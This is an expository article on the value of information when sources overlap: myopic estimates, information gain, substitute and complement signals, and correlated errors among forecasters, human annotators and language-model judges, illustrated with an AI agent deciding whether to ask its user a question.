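# Estimating the value of information when sources overlap

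## What a query is worth, and what one-step estimates leave out

The value of information is the most that a decision-maker should pay for an observation before acting. A doctor can use it to decide whether to order a test, and a software assistant can use it to decide whether to interrupt its user with a question. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the calculation for statistical samples in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard gave a general account in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

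But observations seldom come alone. The doctor may already be waiting for a scan, and the assistant could search the user's old messages instead of asking. The usual calculation values each observation as if no others were pending or could be made later. This often does little harm, but when sources overlap, the estimate can be badly wrong.

### From payoffs to a price

Suppose a decision-maker does not know some state of the world, θ, and must choose an act *a* that will pay u(a, θ). A signal (or source) S is any observation with a statistical relation to θ, such as a test result or a person's reply. Without S, the decision-maker can do no better than the act with the highest expected payoff. With S, the choice can wait until the result is in, and can differ from one result to another. The value of information is the gap between the two:

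v(S) = E_S[ max_a E[u(a, θ) | S] ] − max_a E[u(a, θ)]

The first term is the average payoff over the possible results when the decision-maker chooses the best act after each one. The formula leaves out the cost of observing S. The decision-maker compares that cost with v(S) afterwards and observes S if v(S) is larger.

Reading v(S) as a price requires one more assumption. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) defines the value of an observation as the most the decision-maker would pay for it. To calculate that amount by subtraction, the paper assumes the "delta property": if every outcome of a gamble improves by a fixed sum, the sure payment the decision-maker would accept in its place rises by the same sum. A decision-maker who maximises expected payoff satisfies this property, but one whose attitude to risk changes with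 wealth does not, and the right price for them takes more work to find.

A signal that reveals θ itself gives perfect information. No other signal about θ can be worth more, and the value of perfect information is usually easier to calculate because it doesn't require a model of the source's reliability. If a survey costs more than perfect information would be worth, the decision-maker can reject it without assessing its quality. Nearly all real sources give imperfect information, which shifts the probabilities but leaves some doubt.

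Suppose an agent must choose A or B on a user's behalf, and each is right with probability 0.5. The agent can ask the user, whose answer is right 90% of the time whichever option is right (people misread questions and forget their own constraints). At low stakes, a right choice has a value of 100 and a wrong one 0. Without an answer, the agent expects 50 from either option. If it asks and follows the answer, it expects 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the answer is worth 40. An infallible answer would raise the expected value to 100, so it would be worth 50.

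At high stakes, a right choice still yields 100, but a wrong one yields −300, and the agent can hold back, which yields 0. Choosing without an answer has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 300 = −100, so an agent that hasn't asked holds back. Following an answer has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60. Compared with holding back, the answer is therefore worth 60, and perfect information is worth 100.

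The value of the user's answer depends more on the user's reliability when the stakes are high. With these payoffs, the agent should act only when it is more than 75% sure, since 100p − 300(1 − p) is negative for any lower p. If the user were right only 70% of the time, the agent would hold back whatever the user said, so the answer would be worth nothing. At low stakes, the same answer would still be worth 20.

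### Why a free answer cannot lower the expected payoff

None of these values is negative, and none could be for a decision-maker who updates by Bayes's rule and then takes the best act. I. J. Good published the best-known proof of this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back, through Leonard Savage's 1954 book and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

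To prove this, let g(k, j) be the payoff that act *j* contributes when the observation gives result *k*, weighted by the probability of that result. An agent who looks first gets the sum over *k* of the largest g(k, j). An agent who doesn't look must choose one *j* for every *k*, and gets the largest of the sums. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two expressions differ only in the order of summing and maximising, and that maximising inside the sum can never give a lower result, because the agent who looks can still pick the same *j* every time. In the low-stakes case, when the answer is "A", picking A contributes 45 and picking B contributes 5. When the answer is "B", these values are reversed. Looking first therefore gives 45 + 45 = 90, while committing in advance gives 45 + 5 = 50.

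The two sums are equal when one act is best after every possible result. That is why the 70% answer is worthless at high stakes, and why important news can have no value. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents planning tasks in which an AI agent must get missing facts from a person. In one of them, the agent plans a blend of candy. Today's glucose-syrup price cuts the best attainable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the agent loses the $450 whether or not it asks about the price.

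The theorem applies to an average that the agent calculates beforehand, and it does not guarantee the outcome of any single case. One in ten high-stakes answers is wrong, and with each wrong answer the agent loses 300 that it would have kept by holding back.

It also requires, as Skyrms notes, that looking not alter the thing in question. His example is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is. The decision-maker must also expect to update correctly and then choose well. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) collects the known failures, including cases where the choice of act itself changes the probabilities of the states, and cases where other people react to someone becoming better informed.

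When someone gathers information on another's behalf, the condition most likely to fail is that the decision-maker will use the answer well. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) studies experimenters whose data go to someone else, such as a regulator with a prespecified test, or to a prediction model that nobody will retrain. For rules that act on the updated probabilities, it proves that more information is guaranteed to do no harm only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of those probabilities. The best response to the evidence always meets this condition, but other rules may not. Suppose company policy obliges the agent to do whatever the user's answer favours, however weakly. Even a free answer can then do harm. At high stakes, acting on an answer that is 70% likely to be right has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 =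 −20, while an agent with no answer would have held back and received 0.

### Information gain measures something else

Many systems that choose their own questions use information gain instead of calculating v(S). Information gain is the expected fall in entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in 1956 for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world" (quoted in *Active Inference with People*, 2026).

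In the running example, the agent starts with one bit of uncertainty about which option is right. A 90% accurate answer leaves 0.47 bits on average, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. This gain is the same at both stakes because it doesn't depend on payoffs.

| How often the answer is right | Information gain (bits) | Value at low stakes | Value at high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 | 20 | 0 |
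| 90% | 0.53 | 40 | 60 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 50 | 100 |

The value of one observation equals its information gain in one kind of problem, where the act is to state a probability for each possibility and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. Tuisov (2026) shows this in *Search as Computation Allocation*, but José Bernardo had already made the connection in 1979. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) says that Bernardo's result gave Lindley's measure a place within decision theory, as an expected utility for reporting a distribution. An agent that has to book a flight or pick a treatment faces a different kind of problem, so the equality need not hold.

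In the table, a more informative answer is never less valuable, so information gain would mislead the agent only about how much an answer is worth. Information gain can also rank questions in the wrong order, and Tuisov proves that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large. The construction has two independent unknowns, one that is equally likely to go either way but matters little, and one that is easier to predict but matters a lot. Suppose a mistake about the first loses 1 unit of value, a mistake about the second loses 100, and the second has a 10% chance of differing from what the agent expects. Resolving the first yields 1 bit and prevents an average loss of 0.5, while resolving the second yields only 0.47 bits but prevents an average loss of 10. An agent that follows information gain asks about the first and gets a twentieth of the value it could have had, and more extreme numbers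 can make that fraction arbitrarily small.

Information gain still gives an upper bound on an observation's value. Tuisov shows that if losses lie between 0 and some maximum L, and depend only on the unknown that the information is about, one observation is worth at most L × √(I/2), where I is the information gain in natural units (bits multiplied by 0.693). For the 90% answer at low stakes, the bound is about 43, close to the true value of 40. At high stakes, where the worst choice falls 400 short of the best, the bound is about 172, but the true value is 60. So if the stakes are bounded, an agent can safely skip a question with almost no information gain, but a large gain doesn't prove that a question is worth asking.

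The distinction matters in current work on AI agents that ask their users for clarification. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses information gain to improve agents built on large language models. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that measures of uncertainty don't directly account for how bad a wrong action would be, and they have their agent estimate v(S) instead.

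### Standalone value, marginal value and the myopic estimate

The prices of 40 and 60 are standalone values: what the user's answer is worth when the agent has no other signal. The marginal value of a signal is its value given the other signals that the decision-maker has or will have. For a signal S alongside another signal T,

v(S given T) = v(S, T) − v(T)

where v(S, T) is the value of deciding with both. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) uses the same subtraction. Imagine that at low stakes the agent will in any case read a record that settles which option is right. The record is worth 50 and so is the record together with the user's answer, which leaves the answer a marginal value of 0. The credit depends on which signal one counts first. With the answer already in hand, the record adds 10 to the answer's 40, and the total is 50 either way.

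Tang and colleagues measured how much the two figures can differ in practice. In one of their tasks, an agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles without knowing several of the day's facts. They score each fact by regret, the worst-case loss of the safest plan when the agent does not know whether the fact holds, on a scale where 1 means a plan that cannot be carried out. For the fact that the first vehicle must be back by 10:00, regret is 0.353 if the agent knows only the records and 0.007 if it also knows all the other missing facts. For a 25-minute limit on rides, regret rises from 0 to 0.141. Because these are worst-case losses rather than expected payoffs, they do not measure what a query is worth, but they do show that a ranking of questions by standalone importance can reverse once the agent knows more.

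A myopic estimate, such as the one Dong and colleagues use, assumes that the agent will act immediately after the next observation. For each candidate question, their agent considers the possible replies, works out the best action after each, averages the payoffs, and subtracts the payoff of acting now and a penalty for asking. It asks the user the question with the highest positive result, updates on the reply, and repeats. When no result is positive, it acts. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, so a one-step estimate can be useful.

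Heckerman and colleagues observed that the one-step procedure, as used in medical expert systems, is inconsistent because every round assumes that the next test will be the last, and then another round follows. They knew of little work on how much this affects the results. One early study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease had found no significant loss of accuracy. But they warned that the procedure may stop when no single test is worth its cost, even though a pair of tests would be.

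The myopic estimate leaves out the agent's other sources and the later observations that an answer may lead to. The other sources are signals that will reach the agent before it acts whether or not it asks, or that it could consult instead. As for later observations, Tuisov notes that a step with no myopic value can be worth taking because of what it makes possible next. If another source would have supplied the same fact, the two are substitutes and the myopic estimate is too high. If the answer is useful only together with something the agent has yet to learn, the two are complements and the estimate is too low.

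## Testing whether sources replace or reinforce each other

For a single decision, two sources are substitutes if the value of both together, v(S, T), is less than the sum of their standalone values, v(S) + v(T), and complements if it is greater. The order of the sources doesn't matter, because v(S given T) − v(S) and v(T given S) − v(T) both equal v(S, T) − v(S) − v(T).

### A second answer in the running example

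Suppose the agent already expects to get the user's answer, which is right 90% of the time, and could also ask a colleague of the user who is right just as often. On its own, the colleague's answer would be worth as much as the user's, which is 40 at low stakes and 60 at high stakes.

If the colleague only repeats what the user has said, the second answer never changes what the agent believes, so its marginal value is 0 at both stakes.

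Now suppose the errors are independent, so whichever option is right, a mistake by the user doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the colleague. Both answers are then right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), both are wrong 1% of the time, and they conflict the other 18%. At low stakes, agreement contributes 0.81 × 100 = 81. Conflict leaves the two options equally likely and contributes 0.18 × 50 = 9. The total is 90, the same as with the user's answer alone, so the colleague's answer is still worth 0. The agent is more confident when the answers agree, but it never has a reason to choose differently.

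At high stakes, the agent can hold back when the answers conflict. Agreement contributes 0.81 × 100 − 0.01 × 300 = 78 and conflict contributes 0, so the pair is worth 78. The first answer alone is worth 60, so the second adds 18, all of it from the conflicts. In half of the conflicts (9% of all cases), the user is wrong and holding back avoids a loss of 300, which adds 27 to the expected value. In the other half, the user is right and holding back forgoes a gain of 100, which reduces the expected value by 9. The pair is worth less than the sum of the answers' standalone values, 120, so the answers are still substitutes, but the second now has some value.

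Less reliable sources can instead reinforce each other. Two 70% answers with independent errors are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. When they agree, the agent is 84% sure (0.49 / 0.58), which is above the 75% it needs to act at high stakes. Acting on agreement contributes 0.49 × 100 − 0.09 × 300 = 22. When the answers conflict, the agent doesn't act. The pair is therefore worth 22, even though each answer alone is worth 0. Heckerman and colleagues warned that a one-step procedure would miss this kind of pair.

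At low stakes, the same two answers are complete substitutes, because each is worth 20 alone and the pair is also worth 20. With both answers, the expected payoff is 49 from cases where they agree plus 0.42 × 50 = 21 from cases where they conflict. The total is 70, compared with 50 with no answer. Only the loss from a wrong choice varies in the table, and the agent can always hold back for a payoff of 0.

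| Loss from a wrong choice | One 70% answer | Sum of two standalone values | Both answers together | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 | Substitutes |
| 150 | 25 | 50 | 35.5 | Substitutes |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 31 | Complements |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 22 | Complements |
| 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither is any use |

The sources have the same accuracy and the same independent errors in every row, so we cannot tell from statistics about the sources alone whether they overlap in value. We also need to know what the decision-maker stands to gain and lose.

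### Why a source that is useless alone cannot be a substitute

*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) explains part of this pattern. When a decision-maker has a finite list of acts, each act is best for some region of beliefs. At high stakes, the agent holds back as long as its probability for option A is between 0.25 and 0.75. A single answer that is right 70% of the time moves that probability from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3, both inside the region. The paper proves that if every possible result from a source leaves the agent's beliefs inside one region, that source cannot reduce the value of another, however the two are correlated. The proof has a computer-checked version in the proof language Lean.

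If source S cannot change the decision by itself, its standalone value is 0. Free information cannot lower the expected payoff, so v(S, T) is at least v(T), which equals the sum of the two standalone values. A source can therefore replace another only if it can change the decision by itself.

However, a source that can change the decision may still reinforce another source instead of replacing it. The paper's worked example has three states, three acts and two sources. The first source helps to identify the first state, and the second source helps to identify the second. If the decision-maker is initially torn between those two states, each source is worth 2.5 on its own, but the second is worth only 0.09 once the decision-maker has seen the first. If the decision-maker initially leans towards the third state, for which a safe act is best, seeing the first source raises the value of the second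 from 0.06 to 0.14. The two cases have the same sources and payoffs and differ only in the starting belief.

Shah and colleagues suggest from this that sources are substitutes when they bear on the same choice between acts and complements when they bear on different ones, though they say a precise rule is still missing. The row for a loss of 200 counts against the first half. There, each 70% answer can move the agent from holding back to either A or B, so both answers bear on the same choices, yet together they are worth more than the sum of their separate values. The theorem also needs a finite list of acts. An agent that chooses how much to spend may adjust the amount a little after any news, so it may have no region where the best act stays the same.

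### A stricter test: the same relation in every decision

An agent that must decide which sources to connect before it knows its tasks would benefit from a test that does not depend on the payoffs. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, look for one. They call two signals substitutes only if, in every decision problem, the pair is worth no more than the sum of the signals' separate values, and complements only if it is always worth at least that sum.

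Their clearest example of complements is an enemy's coded message and the key to the code, since neither is useful alone. Their example of substitutes is two advisers who work from the same sources and always give the same advice. A pair can also satisfy both definitions. For example, a document that would settle the agent's choice might be in one of two archives, but never in both. Whatever the decision, searching both archives is then worth exactly the sum of searching each.

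Checking every possible decision one by one is impossible, so Börgers and colleagues reduce the problem to a comparison of two constructed signals:

- *One or the other.* Toss a fair coin. On heads the decision-maker learns S, and on tails T.
- *Both or nothing.* Toss a fair coin. On heads the decision-maker learns S and T, and on tails nothing.

A coin flip that gives you either S or T is worth half of v(S) + v(T), and a coin flip that gives you both or nothing is worth half of v(S, T). So S and T are substitutes in every decision exactly when the first coin flip is worth at least as much as the second in every decision, and complements in every decision exactly when the second is worth at least as much as the first.

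Statisticians can compare two signals using an ordering named after David Blackwell. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines one signal as more informative than another in this ordering if it is more useful for all decision problems. Blackwell proved that this is true exactly when adding noise to the more informative signal could produce the other. The ordering is partial, so many pairs of signals cannot be ranked.

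The two 90% answers with independent errors are an example. "One or the other" always leaves the agent 90% sure, while "both or nothing" leaves it 99% sure in 41% of cases and undecided in the other 59%. At low stakes, "one or the other" is worth 40 and "both or nothing" is worth 20. But if a wrong choice lost 1,000, the agent would need to be more than 90.9% sure before acting. "One or the other" would then be worth nothing, and "both or nothing" would be worth half of (81 − 10), or 35.5. Because each constructed signal is worth more in one of these decisions, the two answers are neither substitutes nor complements under the strict definition.

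Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, uses "complementary" in a different sense. In the paper's example, a firm can consult a credit bureau, an industry report or a technical audit, and picks one after learning what it has to decide. Two sources are complementary relative to a third if being able to choose between the two is at least as valuable as having the third, whatever the decision. The firm never combines signals from different sources, so the correlation between them doesn't matter.

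### Meaning reversal, and the condition for substitutes

Börgers and colleagues get their sharpest results when there are two possible states and each signal has two possible values. With two states, the strict test only needs to cover decisions between two acts, one best when the probability of the first state is above some threshold and the other best when it is below. The test then checks that the relation between the signals never reverses as the threshold moves from 0 to 1.

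For complements, the condition is what they call meaning reversal. Take two results that each make the same state more likely when seen alone. The signals are complements in every decision if and only if, for one of the two states, seeing both results together makes that state no more likely than it was at the start. (Each pair of agreeing results must also be possible.)

A 1993 paper by James Dow and Gary Gorton gives the example of a technology company whose lead engineer may leave to found a competitor. If the engineer's technology is promising, investors want the engineer to stay. If it is likely to fail, they want the engineer to leave, because the company then drops a dubious project and keeps its market. News about either the engineer or the technology can therefore change from good to bad once investors learn about the other.

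Suppose two sources are each right 60% of the time about whether A or B is the correct option, and their answers combine as follows.

| Answers | How often if A is right | How often if B is right | Probability that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "A" | 20% | 30% | 0.40 |
| One "A", one "B" | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Both "B" | 0% | 50% | 0 |

One answer of "A" raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.6, but two lower it to 0.4. At low stakes, each source is worth 10 and the pair is worth 30. At high stakes, each is worth 0 and the pair is worth 35. An agent that counted votes would misread these sources by treating two answers of "A" as strong support for A.

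Of the four results the two signals can give, one is the strongest evidence for A and one is the strongest evidence for B. The signals are substitutes in every decision if and only if the other signal adds nothing after either of these results, again provided that agreeing results are possible. If both of the strongest results come from the same signal, the other signal never adds anything, as when a colleague passes on the user's answer with occasional slips. If they come from different signals, one combination of results can never occur. For example, suppose two reviewers read the same test score, and the strict one passes only high scores while the lenient one fails only low scores. The strict reviewer then never passes what the lenient one fails, so the lenient reviewer's opinion adds nothing after a strict pass, and the strict reviewer's adds nothing after a lenient fail.

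### Why most pairs are neither

Both ways of being substitutes require something to be exactly zero, either the extra information or the probability of some combination of results, so a small change in the probabilities destroys the relationship. Börgers and colleagues show that, with two states and two results, any pair of signals that meets the condition has others arbitrarily close to it that do not. Complements are less fragile, because a pair with a clear meaning reversal keeps it when the probabilities shift slightly. But sources whose errors are independent, and which are each right more often than not, never show such a reversal, since two answers in favour of A always support A more strongly than one.

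Such pairs reinforce each other in some decisions and replace each other in others. Two agreeing answers can make the decision-maker surer than either could alone, so only the pair has value when a decision requires that much certainty. When the acts are nearly tied, one answer is enough to break the tie and the second adds little.

Even a natural example of complements can fail the strict test after a small change. A weather forecast and a report on the forecaster's skill are complements as long as the report carries no information about the weather. If it carries a little, the report alone would change some very close decisions. The forecast may be strong enough to settle those same decisions regardless of the report, in which case the report is valuable only when the forecast is unavailable.

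When signals have more than two possible results, the paper's necessary conditions no longer settle whether sources are substitutes or complements. In one of its examples, two sources sometimes give the same informative answer. The rest of the time, each answer is uninformative alone, but the two together are as informative as the shared answer. Someone who has one source therefore gains from the other only in the second case. The sources are substitutes in every decision if the first case occurs more than half the time, and complements if it occurs less than half the time, yet the example meets the necessary conditions for both at any proportion.

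One way to classify more pairs is to require the classification to hold for fewer decision problems. The paper shows that if the state is a number and payoffs are linear in it, the two-state conditions apply again, with the expected value of the state in place of its probability. For an agent with a known task, the comparison at its actual payoffs is easier still and always gives an answer.

### Partial signals

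In *Informational Substitutes*, Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner return to a fixed decision and starting belief, but ask how much of the other source the decision-maker has seen. A search may return an extract from a record, and a colleague may pass on a summary or a vague hint. They define three grades of substitutes:

- **Weak:** a source never becomes more valuable as the decision-maker acquires other whole signals. This is submodularity, the property behind the guarantees for greedy selection.
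- **Moderate:** in addition, a source is worth at least as much to someone who knows only a definite part of another signal (for a die roll, whether it was high or low) as to someone who knows all of it.
- **Strong:** the same holds when the part is a randomised or noisy version of the other signal.

Complements have the same three grades with the inequalities reversed. Strong implies moderate, and moderate implies weak.

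An example from the paper shows why the grades differ. There are two unknown facts, each equally likely to be yes or no. Each source reports the first fact and a random digit, 0 or 1, and the second fact is whether the two digits differ. A correct guess about the first fact pays 20, and a correct guess about the second pays 10. One source is worth 10, because it turns an even chance of 20 into a certainty. Two sources are worth 15, because together they also reveal the second fact. Since 15 is less than 10 + 10, the sources are weak substitutes.

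The two sources are not moderate substitutes, because the value of the second rises and falls depending on which part of the first the agent has seen.

| What the agent has from the first source | Value of the second source |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| The shared fact only | 0 |
| The digit only | 15 |
| Everything | 5 |

An agent that has read only the shared fact would find the second source worthless and might stop there, even though the second source would be worth 5 once the agent had read the rest of the first. Whole sources can look like substitutes even when some of their parts are complements, so an agent that reads extracts should compare the extracts.

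### When people with overlapping information reveal it

The strong grade matters most when the people who hold the information choose what to disclose. Chen and Waggoner study a prediction market in which traders take turns revising a public forecast. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule assigns each forecast a score, and for each revision the trader receives the new forecast's score minus the previous one's. Traders may revise the forecast several times, so they can withhold information or reveal only part of it.

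If the traders' signals are strictly strong substitutes, the traders rush in every equilibrium, meaning that each reveals everything before the next newcomer's first turn. If the signals are strictly strong complements, traders reveal nothing until they have to. Both results have a converse. For example, when signals are not strong substitutes, there is some order of trading in which no equilibrium that rules out empty threats has every trader rushing.

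The reasoning is clearest with two traders, when Alice moves first, then Bob, then Alice again. The final forecast reflects both signals, so their combined earnings are fixed, and Alice does best by leaving as little as possible for Bob. Bob earns the marginal value of his signal given what Alice has already disclosed. That value is smallest when she discloses everything if the signals are substitutes, and when she discloses nothing if they are complements. Alice could also release a vague or noisy version of her signal, and the strong definition of substitutes is the one that ensures this never beats full disclosure.

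The theorem assumes that traders share a starting belief, maximise their expected score, and can work out from a forecast what the forecaster had seen. Under those conditions, a buyer who pays for each improvement can expect traders to reveal overlapping information early and complementary information late. The paper extends the argument to question-and-answer forums where each participant posts once and is rewarded according to the post's marginal value.

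### Whether a better decision rule can make signals substitutes

A market operator would therefore like the traders' signals to be substitutes, either under every scoring rule or under one the operator can choose. Chen and Waggoner reach mostly negative conclusions about both possibilities.

The paper's main construction is a decision in which information has value only if it can move beliefs outside the range that single signals can produce. Two signals that can do this together are complements for this decision, though they may not be for others. The paper also claims that signals are moderate substitutes in every decision only if any single source conveys everything that all of them convey together. This is too strong, and one counterexample is a yes-or-no answer and a noisy copy of it. The copy is worth nothing in any decision to someone who has the original, but on its own it conveys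 less than the original does. The strict and lenient reviewers are another counterexample. The construction is still sound, and it shows that two sources can't be moderate substitutes in every decision if their agreement gives more certainty than either could alone.

Choosing the payoffs cannot always help either, because some signals are complements in every decision. Suppose two switches are each on with probability 0.6, independently, and we want to know whether their settings differ. Finding one switch off raises the probability that they differ from 0.48 to 0.6, but finding both off rules it out, which is a meaning reversal. Chen and Waggoner prove that the two settings are complements in every decision when the probability of "on" is between 0.25 and 0.75, and leave open whether this holds over a wider range. The condition from Börgers and colleagues covers every probability strictly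 between 0 and 1. No scoring rule would give the holders of these two facts a strict incentive to rush.

In less extreme cases the scoring rule does make a difference. Payoffs that reward the first movements away from the starting belief more than later ones tend to make signals substitutes. Signals with independent errors are always strong substitutes under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, but not always under the quadratic rule, which penalises squared errors. For example, if an event has a starting probability of 0.9 and two signals are each right 80% of the time, one signal improves the expected quadratic score by 0.030 and the two together improve it by 0.068. The signals are complements here because the two together add more than twice what one adds alone. One contrary signal still leaves the event more likely than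 not, but two bring its probability down to 0.36.

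## Measuring how far sources share their errors

In the examples so far, the colleague either repeated the user's answer or made independent errors. Most sources fall somewhere in between, and an agent has to work out where from their past answers. The rate at which two sources agree can be a badly misleading measure of how far they share their errors.

### Agreement and shared error

Two accurate sources often agree simply because both are usually right. When a second opinion is worth less than an independent one, it is usually because it tends to be wrong on the same cases as the first.

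To measure this, take past cases where you know the right answer. Record 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer, then calculate the correlation r between the two sources' records. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both sources fail on exactly the same cases. If the sources have error rates p₁ and p₂, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance alone, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this identity to pairs of language models that check the same claims. In that study, "both wrong" means both models accept a false claim.

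The table gives three pairs of sources answering a question with two options.

| Accuracy of each source | Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 85.5% | 5.5% | 91% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 48% | 28% | 76% |

The 60% sources agree least often, but 37% of their agreements are wrong, compared with about 1% for the 90% sources with independent errors. Someone who used agreement to measure overlap would rank these two pairs in the wrong order.

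Part of the correlation may come from cases that are hard for everyone. A buyer should still count that part, because a second opinion on a hard case is likely to be wrong too.

### How many independent sources a group is worth

The effect of correlation is easiest to derive for numerical estimates. Suppose n sources each estimate a repair bill. Their errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The sources are interchangeable, so the agent should give them equal weight. The variance of the average has n terms for the sources' own variances and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

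(1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n

The average of m independent sources would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

We can also write the variance of the average as rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n. Adding sources shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, which is the error they all share. For positive r, the effective number of sources therefore never exceeds 1/r.

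Ten sources with r = 0.3 are worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7 independent ones, and adding more sources can't raise the total above 3.3. With r = 0.5, ten sources are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, and the limit is 2. The first two are already worth 1.33, so the other eight together add less than half an independent source.

This way of counting comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They model each source as an estimate with an error, and focus on jointly normal errors, which are tractable and which they expect to be a reasonable approximation in practice. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* restates their formula for equal correlations. Clemen and Winkler found that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low", that the value of each further source can fall rapidly, and that the total value can level off well below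 the value of perfect information.

The repair bill illustrates both findings about value. Suppose the agent's loss is the square of its error, its starting uncertainty has variance 100, and each source's error also has variance 100. If everything is normally distributed and the sources' errors are unrelated to the true bill, m effective sources cut the expected loss from 100 to 100/(1 + m). The table shows the sources' combined value.

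| Number of sources | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 60.6 | 57.1 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 69.4 | 62.5 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 73.0 | 64.5 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 76.9 | 66.7 |

Suppose perfect information is worth 100. If r is 0.5, the second source adds 7.1, instead of the 16.7 it would add if r were 0, and the tenth adds about 0.2. An unlimited number of these sources is worth no more than two independent ones.

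Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising that an expert who is correlated with the existing ones usually adds very little. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of forecasting research, describes how Clemen and John Guerard extended the 1985 model to forecasts of US national output. They found that, for the current quarter, one econometric forecast was worth obtaining in addition to a naive extrapolation, but a second did not appear to be.

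The formula needs adjusting when sources differ in accuracy. Suppose one source's typical error is twice as large as another's. The weaker source would still help if their errors were independent, but at r = 0.5 it adds nothing, because the best weighted average gives it a weight of zero. In general, this happens when r equals the smaller typical error divided by the larger.

### Measurements among language models

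Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, and some take a vote among several judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 human annotators.

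The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models used as judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Five judges were worth 1.96 on average, and by the formula, a tenth judge would add only 0.03. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, but with independent errors they would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

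*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shopping. The average correlation was 0.36 overall, 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. A new prompt for an existing model therefore added less information than a model from a new family.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared small open models with more capable commercial ones as judges. Each judge chose the better of two responses, and the researchers checked its choices against reference labels. The average correlation was 0.21 for five open models with two prompts each, and 0.56 for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company. These three commercial models were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

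| Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 21 configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 open judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Better models can therefore give worse second opinions on each other's answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had found the same tendency in public test results for hundreds of models. They measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. For one pair with no publicly stated connection, the rate was more than 99%.

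When questions have several options, a majority vote can fail because models share the same wrong answer. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge also roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on the others. Voting can still help, as it did in *SynthAVE*, where the panel outperformed every one of its members.

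The effective number doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. When Hossain and colleagues added five open judges to six commercial ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups' errors had little in common. On one dataset, the vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. The open judges were right only 66% of the time on that dataset. On a second dataset, where the two groups were closer in accuracy, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three commercial models. A buyer should therefore look for a source that is accurate enough to improve the vote and makes different errors from the existing sources.

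### Measurements among people

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. The formula then gives an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, well below the models' 0.33 to 0.39.

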